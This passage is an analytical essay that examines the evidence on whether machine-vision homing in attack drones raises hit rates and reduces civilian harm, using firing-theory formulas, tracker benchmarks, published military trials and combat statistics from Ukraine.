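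Homing over the last stretch of flight can't help drones that never get that far, so it cannot raise the hit rate above the share of drones that reach the target area. If a reported hit rate is 75 percent, either at least three-quarters of all drones reached the target area or some of the losses were left out of the count. The Ukrainian developer complained, among other things, that it was hard to get homing quadcopters within range of a target at all.

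### From miss distance to hits

For the last factor, the chance of hitting if the lock holds, there is a standard formula that uses CEP, the radius within which half of the weapons land. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

chance of landing within R = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

R is the distance within which a landing counts as a hit. If R is 2 metres, a weapon with a CEP of 4 metres hits 16 percent of the time, and a weapon with a CEP of 1 metre hits 94 percent of the time. The hit rate depends only on the ratio of R to CEP, so a military can get the same improvement by making weapons more accurate or by increasing R with a bigger explosion. A weapon with a CEP of 4 metres needs an R of 8 metres to reach 94 percent, and it then destroys 16 times the area that it would with an R of 2 metres.

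A more accurate weapon can do the same job with a much smaller explosion, which is probably the clearest theoretical reason to expect guidance to protect bystanders. But this only helps if the attacker chooses a smaller explosive. Conetta (2017), a critic of American claims about precision warfare, points out that guided bombs often weigh 500 to 2,000 pounds, and that the larger ones destroy or kill almost everything within 35 metres. Small FPV drones have the advantage of a smaller explosion, whether or not they home.

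The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed, equally large in every direction and centred on the target. Washburn warns that people use it even when weapons scatter much more along the line of flight than across it. He also distinguishes this scatter from bias, an error that all the shots share. If the target's location is wrong, for example, the shots can land close together in the wrong place.

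Bias can make a more accurate weapon less likely to hit its target. Suppose the aim point is 5 metres from the real target and R is still 2 metres. A weapon with a CEP of 4 metres hits the target about 6 percent of the time, by luck, while one with a CEP of 1 metre hits it less than once in a thousand attempts. A wrong designation has much the same effect, except that the more precise weapon then hits somebody else.

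Homing drones also break the assumption of a normal distribution. If 60 percent of them land within half a metre of the target and the other 40 percent lose their lock and fly off, the CEP is below half a metre. The formula would predict that practically every drone lands within 2 metres, but 40 percent don't. A CEP for a homing weapon is hard to interpret unless the tester says what happened to the weapons that lost their lock.

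### What homing changes in a worked example

Imagine a unit that wants 60 hits on the right targets. Its pilots have a hit rate of 15 percent by hand and 75 percent with homing, and 10 percent of their designations are wrong in both cases. The number of launches it needs is

launches = 60 ÷ (hit rate × 0.9)

which comes to about 444 by hand and 89 with homing. Both produce about 67 hits in all, of which about 7 are on wrong targets. The number of stray misses, meaning drones that hit nothing anyone had designated, falls from 378 to 22.

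Homing therefore prevents most misses but does not prevent hits on wrong targets, and the right-target rate stays at 90 percent. Homing should greatly reduce harm to civilians if that harm comes mainly from stray drones, but should barely change it if the harm comes mainly from mistaken identity.

The lock may also jump, making the drone hit an object the pilot didn't mark. If this happens in 3 percent of launches, 72 percent hit the marked target. The unit then needs about 93 launches, and wrong-target hits rise from 7 to 9. This estimate counts every jump as a wrong-target hit, though some would land on another enemy vehicle, and assumes that pilots flying by hand never make a similar mistake.

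Compared with flying by hand, homing gave the unit about 355 fewer stray misses but roughly three more hits on wrong targets. With these numbers, homing does less harm to civilians unless a wrong-target hit is at least 130 times as harmful as an average stray miss. The difference in harm may be that large in open country, where many stray drones crash in empty fields, while a drone that homes on the wrong car is very likely to hurt whoever is inside. The case for homing is much stronger in a town, where a stray drone might land on a balcony or in a busy street.

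### If easier strikes lead to more strikes

In the example so far, the unit stops after 60 hits on the right targets. But it may well continue, and the last row below shows what happens if it launches as many drones as before.

| Case | Launches | Right-target hits | Wrong-target hits | Stray misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 444 | 60 | 7 | 378 |
| Homing | 89 | 60 | 7 | 22 |
| Homing, and the lock sometimes jumps | 93 | 60 | 9 | 23 |
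| The same drones, but as many launches as by hand | 444 | 288 | 45 | 111 |

(The numbers are rounded.) With 444 launches, the unit hits nearly five times as many right targets and nearly seven times as many wrong ones, though stray misses still fall by 70 percent. If the unit has already used up its best targets, more of the additional designations could be wrong. If 20 percent of them were wrong instead of 10 percent, wrong-target hits would rise to about 71.

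The philosopher Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, examines a similar argument about whole wars. Drones spare their pilots and probably save money. People tend to do more of something when its downsides shrink, so countries with drones can be expected to enter more wars. Ord thinks the argument has force but sees gaps in it. Part of what drones save is lives, some wars may be worth joining, and the advantage may disappear once the other side has drones too. The same reasoning also implies that better battlefield medicine leads to more wars, since it saves soldiers' lives too, yet hardly anyone objects to better medicine on those grounds.

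Conetta applies the argument to individual strikes too, suggesting that air forces use up the safety they gain from accuracy by attacking targets with more civilians nearby. He writes that destroying a target might now take 2 percent as many weapons as in the Vietnam War era, but that American forces have dropped more than 220,000 bombs in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria since 2001. He blames confidence in precision for many deadly mistakes. These figures can't prove his argument, because nobody knows how many wars or strikes there would have been without guided bombs.

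Within a single war, the outcome depends on what limits the number of strikes. If a unit has plenty of drones but finds few targets, homing lets it use fewer drones on each. A unit that finds more targets than it can attack will use the drones it saves on other targets. A shortage of pilots can also limit strikes, and homing eases that shortage. CSIS reports that training on drones with autonomous features can take as little as 30 minutes to a day. An army short of drones and pilots would probably be closer to the last row of the table than to the second.

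More strikes are not necessarily worse for civilians overall. Ord's other main point is that we have to consider what a new weapon replaces. If homing drones take over work that artillery used to do, the comparison should include the shells that armies no longer fire. The additional hits on enemy trucks might also shorten a war, but we can't use the product model to work out whether they would.

### Predictions that evidence can test

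If this account is right, several things should show up in tests and in records of the fighting:

1. Trackers should do well with a clear view of a distinctive object, and much worse when something hides it, when lookalikes are nearby, when it looks small or when the lock has to last a long time.
2. Homing should raise the hit rate most where jamming or terrain cuts the link near the target, and the gain should look smaller when the count includes drones that never arrived.
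3. Homing should help inexperienced pilots more than experts.
4. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable should get much of the same benefit without homing, because jamming doesn't affect them. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to these drones while machine vision was still giving trouble. If they hit about as often as homing drones do, most of the gain comes from keeping control near the target and little of it from better steering. Moving targets and unskilled pilots should be the exceptions.
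5. The right-target rate should stay roughly where it was. It could fall if pilots lock on from so far away that they can't identify the target properly, or if the lock often jumps. It could rise if pilots who no longer have to fly the final approach use the time to check what they are attacking and can still call the drone off.
6. Civilian harm per strike should fall where stray weapons cause most of it, and stay about the same where misidentification does. Total harm could rise in either case if units respond to a better hit rate with enough additional strikes, so a record that gives only the harm per strike can't settle whether civilians are safer.

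## Controlled tests of target tracking and of homing weapons

The first of these predictions is the easiest to check, because computer scientists already test trackers on shared collections of video in which people have marked the true position of one object in every frame.

Most scores are calculated from overlap, which is the area that the tracker's box or outline shares with the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. A box of the right size that is off to one side by a sixth of its width scores about 0.71.

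### Ordinary scenes and lookalikes

LaSOT is a standard video benchmark of fairly ordinary scenes. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) reports that the largest version of DAM4SAM, the lookalike-resistant tracker that lost the white rabbit in the snow, scores 75.1 out of 100 on LaSOT. The same tracker scores 60.9 on a harder extension of LaSOT. *Segment Anything with Motion, Geometry, and Semantic Adaptation* (2026) describes the extension as 150 videos averaging 2,393 frames, and lists hidden objects and distractors of the same class among the difficulties in such benchmarks. The drop fits the prediction, though the extension is harder in several ways.

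Another collection, DiDi, focuses on lookalikes. According to *EdgeDAM* (2026), it has 180 videos of about 1,500 frames each, and more than a third of the frames contain something easy to confuse with the target. The paper compares several trackers on DiDi, including SAM 2.1, the general-purpose model that DAM4SAM builds on.

| Tracker | Overlap | Share of frames tracked | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
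| SAM 2.1 | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.649 |
| DAM4SAM | 0.727 | 0.944 | 0.694 |
| EdgeDAM | 0.882 | 0.973 | 0.926 |

DAM4SAM outlines objects barely more accurately than SAM 2.1, but it loses them in about 6 percent of frames instead of 11. Its main addition is a memory for distractors, so lookalikes probably caused a good part of SAM 2.1's failures. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* shows SAM 2.1 switching to the wrong zebra when something partly hid the one it was tracking, and failing to find a bus again after it had disappeared completely and come back.

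EdgeDAM's scores are much higher, and it ran in real time on an iPhone 15, but its lead may be smaller than it looks. For the two other trackers, overall quality is within about 0.01 of overlap multiplied by the share of frames tracked. For EdgeDAM, that product is 0.86 but the reported quality is 0.93, so the calculation may have differed.

The 2026 tracking paper also uses four benchmarks in which the object to follow is a drone. One of them has 20 videos averaging 1,240 frames. These benchmarks resemble a drone strike more than a video of a zebra does, because they have small targets, shaking cameras and erratic movement. But they don't reproduce the view from a camera diving at the target.

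### Why a benchmark score is not a hit rate

Two trackers that each follow the object in 90 percent of frames could perform very differently on a drone. One that briefly loses the object halfway through every video and then finds it again might hit every time, while one that loses it for the last tenth of every video might never hit.

The benchmark also gives the tracker a correct box at the start, whereas a pilot has to place the lock on a shaky and possibly delayed picture. The experiments in the 2026 paper ran on a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which cheap drones don't carry, although EdgeDAM's phone demonstration makes this less of an obstacle than it was. No benchmark covers wind, dead batteries or drones that a jammer stops before their cameras pick up a target.

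Some of the differences favour the drone. A DiDi video lasts about 50 seconds at 30 frames a second. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 400 metres in about 14 seconds, so its tracker has less time to fail. It also doesn't need a very good overlap to hit a truck. Benchmarks are useful for ranking trackers and showing what makes them fail, but nobody can convert a score of 0.69 into a hit rate without flight tests.

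### Ten hits in ten launches

Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, relays a small trial, reported by Le Monde in November 2025, of The Fourth Law's TFL-1, a homing module that steers an FPV drone over its last 400 to 500 metres. After a demonstration, a front-line unit ordered a first batch. The first ten launches all hit their designated targets, including some in "radio shadow", where the pilot's signal doesn't reach. A soldier involved in the trials said the module could follow a moving target from 400 metres, but Velhan doesn't say how many of the ten targets were moving or whether anyone was jamming.

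Ten out of ten is a hit rate of 100 percent, but a module that sometimes misses can also hit ten times in a row. The exact 95 percent interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the hit rate at which ten straight hits would still happen 2.5 percent of the time:

lower end = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The upper end is 100 percent, so the trial can't distinguish a module that hits 70 percent of the time from one that always hits. If both figures count launches in the same way, though, the trial is strong evidence that the module beat the 10 to 15 percent success rate that Ukrainian operators reported to CSIS for ordinary FPV missions.

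The interval also assumes that nobody picked these ten launches because they went well. Velhan reports that about 20 brigades use TFL-1. If the true hit rate were 80 percent and every brigade recorded its first ten launches, about two brigades would have perfect records by chance, and a company would want to tell journalists about those two. Another unit, the Nemesis brigade, succeeded in only about half of its first 20 combat strikes. If the two units had the same true hit rate, all the misses would fall in the Nemesis group by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Something else must have differed, such as the conditions, the pilots or the counting.

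### The German and British trials

In October 2025, the British and German armies tried out loitering munitions from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark. Most public information about the results comes from leaks to newspapers, and the accounts conflict.

The British trial took place during Haraka Storm, an exercise in Kenya. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Stark brought four Virtus drones and launched two, both of which missed. Virtus also missed twice in the German trial at Munster. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) reports that one of those drones missed by more than 150 metres. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reports that one drone in Germany strayed from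 its path and came down among trees after its battery caught fire.

By the same calculation as before, four misses in four launches are compatible with a true hit rate of anything up to 60 percent. They are also poor evidence about homing, because the accounts don't show whether the homing or the aircraft failed. A tracker that drifts from a truck's cab to its trailer doesn't produce a miss of 150 metres. The drone may have lost its lock early or never had one.

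In *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, Stark told Militarnyi that the exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. Both accounts can be true if most of those missions didn't end in an attack.

Helsing's HX-2 did far better. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports five hits in the British trial and 17 in the German one, while The Jerusalem Post reverses the two numbers. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, report 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster, in Germany, which supports Jalopnik's figures. That result gives an interval for the hit rate of 80 to 100 percent. None of these articles gives the number of launches behind the five hits.

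IMI, a German research group critical of the military, cites the Süddeutsche Zeitung as reporting that the drones in the German trial carried no live ammunition. The newspaper also remarked that the tabloid Bild's account was very favorable to Helsing, and that Helsing's head of communications used to be Bild's chief editor. The figure of 17 hits may still be accurate, but this connection is a reason to want the test report itself.

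The German military, the Bundeswehr, has since held at least three more rounds. In December 2025, soldiers launched drones at a truck-sized target in the Altmark training area. Kohanets and Frolova report that General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's most senior officer, put the hit probability of both HX-2 and Virtus above 90 percent. That percentage does not indicate how many launches it was based on, since ten hits in 11 and 950 in 1,000 are both above 90 percent. Breuer was answering critics and arguing that the results were good enough to start buying the drones.

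The next round, at Ohrdruf, included moving targets. SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) explains that the operator sees a target on the screen and decides whether to attack it, and the munition can then continue on its own. This is homing on a designated target, so the result is directly relevant, but SPARTANAT reports only that the attacks succeeded.

In November 2026 both drones flew with live warheads at Meppen. The procurement office, quoted in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* (Wiegold, 2026), wanted proof that they reliably hit given targets and that the warhead then worked as intended. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that both passed. For Virtus, this was a turnaround from 13 months earlier. Neither account gives the number of hits that counted as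 reliable.

The most informative result for HX-2 comes from a US Army test in Lithuania in 2026, during an exercise called Project Flytrap. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports that the drone flew 17 of the exercise's roughly 200 sorties and scored 15 hits and two near misses while its software tracked targets under jamming. The hit rate was 88 percent, with an interval from 64 to 99 percent. A "near miss" could mean one metre or 20. Still, the drone did well, and this is the only one of these trials that included jamming and counted both launches and misses.

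### The American competitions

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme runs much larger trials. In a series of competitions called Gauntlets, companies enter small one-way attack drones, military operators fly them, and the Pentagon uses the scores to help decide which ones to buy.

The first Drone Dominance Gauntlet began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that roughly 100 people, mostly from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations, trained for two hours and then had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away. Each team used up ten drones. In another mission, they searched for targets in an urban area, where buildings obstruct the radio signal. The tests did not include jamming or night flights.

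A Shrike drone that trails a fibre-optic cable won with 99.3 points out of 100, and the runner-up had 87.5. This is weak support for the prediction that a cable brings much of the benefit of homing by giving the pilot a clear picture until impact. *Gauntlet Phase 1*, also from Inside Unmanned Systems, explains that the score combined the two missions with the operators' opinions and the company's production capacity, so a company could gain points by having a bigger factory. The organisers also didn't separate drones that homed from drones that people flew all the way.

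Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes officials who said that only 24 percent of drones in this round reached 10 kilometres. Even perfect homing could not have raised the hit rate at that distance above 24 percent, and there was no jamming.

The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, was much harder. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* lists plans for longer ranges, tighter urban missions and continuous electronic warfare. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* that the Ukrainian company Phantom Defense built the defences the drones had to get past. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies.

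Officials announced that each of the 11 models they tested at long distance "made it to 15 km", and they compared this result with the earlier 24 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent counts drones and the new result counts models. A model may have been counted even if only one drone of that model reached 15 km. The drones have very likely improved, but these figures don't show by how much.

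The company Neros came first in the close-quarters missions and third in the long-distance ones. It says its winning drone can "fly itself to an operator-selected target" (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). Perennial Autonomy, which led the long-distance missions, credits its drones with "precise, autonomous engagement". So at least one drone with homing did very well against serious defences. The Pentagon hasn't published how often the drone's operators used the homing, or how often it hit when they did. Based on the scores, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.

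This is frustrating because 1,858 sorties is a large sample. If all of them were attacks, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for the overall hit rate and about 11 for the hit rate of a typical model. By comparison, the trial that newspapers in Germany argued about had perhaps 20 launches.

### The comparison nobody has published

The obvious way to test homing is to have the same pilots fly the same drone at the same targets, with homing on for half the flights and off for the other half. Searches in early December 2026 found no government report of such a test. Helsing and Stark both build homing into their drones, so comparing them shows which company had the better product that month but doesn't measure the effect of homing. Comparing TFL-1's ten launches with the usual FPV hit rate mixes the effect of homing with differences in pilots, targets and jamming.

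A test of a French laser-guided bomb isolates the effect of homing better. The testers deliberately gave the bomb coordinates about 100 metres from the real target, which someone on the ground was marking with a laser. The bomb landed less than a metre from the target. A bomb that relied on those coordinates alone would have missed by about 100 metres, so homing clearly reduced the miss distance here. But this was one launch of an expensive bomb at a fixed target, and the coordinate error was artificial.

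A test with small drones would not need to be large. If homing raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, as in the invented example earlier, a dozen launches with homing and a dozen without would usually show it. Detecting a rise from 60 to 80 percent would take about 80 of each. The second Gauntlet was large enough to include both tests many times over.

### What was on the range

The table puts the conditions of the live trials side by side.

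| Trial | Run by | Jamming | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, first launches | Ukrainian front-line unit | Not reported; some targets out of radio reach | At least some tracking of a moving target | 10 hits in 10 |
| Kenya, October 2025 | British Army | Not reported | Movement not reported | Virtus 0 in 2; HX-2 5 or 17 hits |
| Munster, October 2025 | Bundeswehr | Not reported | Movement not reported | Virtus 0 in 2; HX-2 probably 17 in 17 |
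| Altmark, December 2025 | Bundeswehr | Not reported | Truck-sized; movement not reported | "More than 90%" |
| Fort Benning, early 2026 | Pentagon | None | Stationary | Hits not published |
| Ohrdruf, spring 2026 | Bundeswehr | Not reported | Stationary and moving | "Successful" |
| Lithuania, 2026 | US Army | Yes | Movement not reported | HX-2 15 hits in 17 |
| Fort Carson, 2026 | Pentagon | Planned as continuous | Movement not reported | Hits not published |
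| Meppen, November 2026 | Bundeswehr | Not reported | Movement not reported | Both drones passed |

Few of these tests use moving targets. In the American planning documents, moving targets don't appear until the third and fourth Gauntlets, and the third isn't due until spring 2027. But in theory, homing should have the greatest advantage over a pilot with a delayed picture when the target is moving.

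None of the accounts mentions decoys, civilian vehicles or dummies standing in for bystanders. The accounts that give results give them as hit rates. They mention miss distance only for the failure at Munster, which missed by 150 metres, and for the two near misses in Lithuania, where "near" is not defined.

The results of these tests don't include a right-target rate. When the target is the only truck on the range, an operator can hardly designate the wrong one, and the lock has no other truck to jump to. The urban mission at Fort Benning was a partial exception, since the soldiers had to find their targets themselves, and evaluators recorded how long that took. The Pentagon hasn't said whether anyone also recorded how often a team attacked the wrong thing. Testers could easily measure the rate by parking a few similar trucks around the designated one, and the DiDi results suggest that some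 locks would end up on the wrong truck.

These trials did not measure harm to civilians. The German drones tested in October 2025 carried no live ammunition. Those at Meppen did, but the procurement office wanted to know whether the warhead had its intended effect on the target, not how far away a person would have been safe.

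## Hit rates reported from the war in Ukraine

Weapons used in Ukraine face jamming, bad weather and evasive targets, which most of these trials left out. Hits are also harder to count in combat, because crews often can't see how an attack ended. Armies keep their records secret, and many of the published numbers come from companies that sell the equipment. Nearly all of these numbers are hit rates, so they are only indirect evidence of the right-target rate and of harm to civilians.

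### Drones flown by hand

Operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones have a success rate of 10 to 15 percent, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent. It is unclear which launches these rates include, and CSIS doesn't specify whether a drone that hits a tank without damaging it counts as a success.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report from November 2024, gives higher hit rates. A Ukrainian official had told Reuters in July that the rate for most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots might manage only 10 percent. CSIS gives the 30 to 50 percent range for the best pilots, not for ordinary units. Jamming may have become worse between the two sets of interviews, or the official may have counted differently. Either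 way, the hit rate without homing, which any claim about homing needs as a baseline, is uncertain by a factor of about three.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most clearly defined count. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, hit it and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Interference from other drones ended at least 3 percent, and Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about ended another 3 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit the target but its warhead failed. Other causes, such as dead batteries and collisions with trees, accounted for the remaining 10 percent or so.

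The 43 percent excludes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. With those included, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent, so the team declined roughly a third to a half of the requests. Jajcay also estimates that a quarter of the drones had faults that kept them from taking off.

Readers can use these details to recalculate the same team's hit rate under different definitions. All the drones in this table flew without homing.

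| Counted as a launch | Counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every mission that commanders requested | Drone explodes on the target | 20–30% |
| Every drone prepared for take-off, if nobody could repair the faulty ones | Drone explodes on the target | About 32% |
| Every sortie | Drone explodes on the target | 43% |
| Every sortie | Drone reaches the target, exploding or not | 53% |
| Every sortie that radio interference didn't end | Drone explodes on the target | 68% |
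| Every sortie that radio interference didn't end | Drone reaches the target, exploding or not | 84% |

Without adding any software, a company could truthfully report a hit rate above 80 percent for drones like these by leaving out the ones that jammers stopped and ignoring the duds. The same choices could inflate any hit rate for homing drones that is reported without definitions.

The hit rate also depends on the choice of targets. The vast majority of the team's sorties were against targets already hit by another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb dropped by a reusable drone. A disabled vehicle is presumably easier to hit than one that is driving away. Jajcay estimates that fewer than 10 percent of missions made a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. An army that used its FPV drones only for those difficult strikes would probably report a much lower hit rate than 43 percent,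 even with the same pilots.

Jajcay's definition of success requires the drone to hit the target the team intended, so a strike on the wrong truck would not count. The definition doesn't cover whether commanders had chosen the right target.

The team's pilots often lost their signal near the ground. They sometimes got around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way. Jajcay writes that this made strikes on small targets such as doorways much less precise. Homing steers the drone during this last part of the flight.

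### The rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent

The best-known figure for homing in combat comes from the CSIS study, published in March 2025. It reports that "autonomous navigation" raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, making them three to four times more likely to succeed.

CSIS presents no strike logs to support these numbers. They come from interviews, and according to the study, several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. People who work with these drones every day would probably notice a figure that was wildly wrong, but some of them may have been repeating a number they had all heard. The official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 had already predicted that AI-operated drones could hit around 80 percent of the time. That prediction may have been accurate, or it may have influenced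 the later estimates.

CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Unless someone counted the drones independently, this only restates the reported hit rates, because the average number of launches per hit is one divided by the hit rate. Eight or nine launches correspond to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, and one or two to a rate of 50 percent or more.

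The size of the gain depends heavily on which hand-flown drones one compares with.

| Baseline | Hit rate by hand | Gain if homing drones hit 70–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, in its comparison with homing | 10–20% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| CSIS, most missions | 10–15% | 4.7 to 8 times |
| CSIS, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 1.4 to 2.7 times |
| Reuters' official, most units | 30–50% | 1.4 to 2.7 times |
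| Jajcay's team, per sortie | 43% | 1.6 to 1.9 times |

The figure of "three to four times" is therefore somewhat low for CSIS's own comparison and too high for good pilots. This pattern fits the theoretical prediction that homing helps beginners most, but doesn't confirm it, because the table assumes that every pilot reaches a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent with homing, and CSIS doesn't report separate results for beginners and experts.

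Homing may not account for all of the improvement either. The CSIS study uses "autonomous navigation" to cover more than steering toward a locked target. VGI-9, for example, also has a cruise control that holds the drone's course while its link is jammed, and CSIS writes that this feature alone significantly increases the chances of success. Cruise control makes a drone more likely to reach the target area, where homing makes it more likely to hit, so a military that bought only the homing function might see a smaller improvement.

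The study gives a much less favourable account of miss distance. It describes striking precision as "not very high", which matches the operators' talk of a "reasonable impact radius". Another maker, ZIR System, gives a precision of roughly 90 centimetres for its module. Both descriptions can be right. If the 90 centimetres is a CEP, which CSIS doesn't specify, the drone would almost always hit the tank but usually miss its weak spot. The standard formula gives a 97 percent chance of landing within two metres of the aim point and a 19 percent chance of landing within half a metre.

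### Better units, easier targets and missing flights

The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 amounted to about one in 200 of the drones it built that year, so commanders could be selective about who used them and for what. The true number was probably higher, as Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, cautions in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. The Ukrainian software company NORDA Dynamics told Reuters in 2024 that it alone had delivered more than 10,000 units of its homing software. But even several times as many AI-enhanced drones would have been a small part of the fleet.

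If the best units got the homing modules first, comparing their hit rate with the average drone's overstates the modules' effect. Suppose expert teams hit 40 percent of the time when steering by hand, and the army as a whole hits 15 percent of the time. With homing drones, the experts reach 75 percent. That is five times the army's average but less than twice the experts' own earlier rate.

The choice of targets could distort the comparison in either direction. CSIS writes that VGI-9 works best against large, valuable targets such as tanks and artillery, which are easier to track than a soldier or a motorcycle. If crews saved their homing drones for these, the hit rate would look better than it would in general use. But Ukraine's deputy defence minister told Reuters that units were using AI systems in a targeted way in special operations, and NORDA's chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk,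 said the systems had enabled strikes on jammer-protected targets that had not been worth attacking before. If crews used homing drones mainly on protected targets, the hit rate could understate the benefit of homing, because hitting 50 percent of such targets could be harder than hitting 80 percent of abandoned vehicles.

Hits are also harder to count with homing drones than with hand-flown ones. Homing matters most when the pilot has lost the video feed, and then the pilot can't see whether the drone hit. Vovchuk said crews could not always confirm strikes visually because of the jamming around valuable targets. The company was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets.

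A unit might launch 100 weapons and confirm 40 hits and 20 misses, with nobody seeing how the other 40 flights ended. Its hit rate is 40 percent if it counts the unseen flights as misses, 67 percent if it leaves them out, and 80 percent if it counts them as hits. A reconnaissance drone watching the strike can settle many of these cases, but not every strike has one.

Jajcay's statistics allow a rough estimate of how much homing could have helped one fairly typical team. Radio interference ended about 37 of every 100 sorties. If homing had saved all of those sorties, and they had then succeeded as often as the rest, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 68 percent. If the pilot could have locked on before the interference in only half of them, the rate would have risen to about 56 percent.

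Homing does not make warheads more reliable, and about one in five of the team's drones that hit a target failed to explode. Even if every drone had hit its target, only about 81 percent of sorties would have succeeded. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent by Jajcay's definition therefore requires either almost no other failures or much better warheads. The people CSIS interviewed may have had more reliable drones, but they more likely counted hits whether or not the warhead exploded, or left out drones that never reached their targets.

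Homing very probably raised hit rates in Ukraine, because it addresses the largest cause of failure that Jajcay recorded. For competent pilots in heavy jamming, his numbers fit a gain of one-third to two-thirds better than a threefold or fourfold gain, though beginners could gain much more.

An army-wide hit rate would not depend on which units get the modules first. If hand-flown drones hit 15 percent of the time and homing drones 75 percent, the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of 2024 would have raised the overall rate only to 15.3 percent, too little to notice. But Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. At that share, the overall rate should triple to 45 percent. An army that knows how many drones it used and how many strikes it confirmed could check this without an experiment, provided that jamming and the mix of targets stayed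 about the same.

Breaking Defense makes a much larger claim, calling the same plan "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That doesn't follow from the numbers in the article. If half the drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the total number of drones stays the same, the number of hits rises by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

### Later reports from pilots and makers

The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that last-mile targeting has become fairly standard on FPV drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the newspaper that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent with his company's products, though he called the results preliminary. If both figures describe the same brigade before and after it adopted the products, the comparison is better than the one in the CSIS study, but the brigade might also have received better drones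 or easier targets in the meantime. One unit's first ten launches with the company's TFL-1 module all hit, but the Nemesis brigade succeeded with it only about half the time.

Azhnyuk's figure isn't fully independent of the CSIS range either, because CSIS interviewed him. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She also said that software can tell a tank from a person but cannot yet reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. With homing, the pilot still makes that judgement.

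The technical improvement Azhnyuk describes is plausible. He says the software now recognises a vehicle as it drives through shadows or along a tree line, where a simpler tracker that follows a set of pixels would lose it. That would address one of the main weaknesses found in the tracking benchmarks.

In a Reuters report from November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder describe one strike from the point of view of the pilot, call sign Mex. He attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". A single success can't establish a hit rate, and units are more likely to tell reporters about successes. But the strike supports the idea that homing lets pilots attack targets they otherwise couldn't. This wouldn't necessarily raise the hit rate, because the new targets may be harder to hit.

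Mex also said that the system has a memory of objects such as cars and motorcycles, and will adjust to a car if he places the mark from two or three kilometres away. That makes the pilot's job easier but gives the software some influence over which object the drone hits. If the mark falls between two cars that are close together, the software might adjust to the wrong one, and the strike would look accurate to anyone who didn't know which car the pilot meant. Pavlov and Hunder also report that, according to people in the industry, the software often still needs improvement and its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

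The American company Shield AI makes a similar claim to Azhnyuk's for larger weapons. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, from June 2026, quotes a figure from the company's president, Ryan Tseng, that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. Hivemind also helps aircraft navigate without satellite signals, so this figure too covers more than homing. Tseng is selling the software, and the meaning of his figure depends heavily on whether the company counts weapons that enemy air defences shot down.

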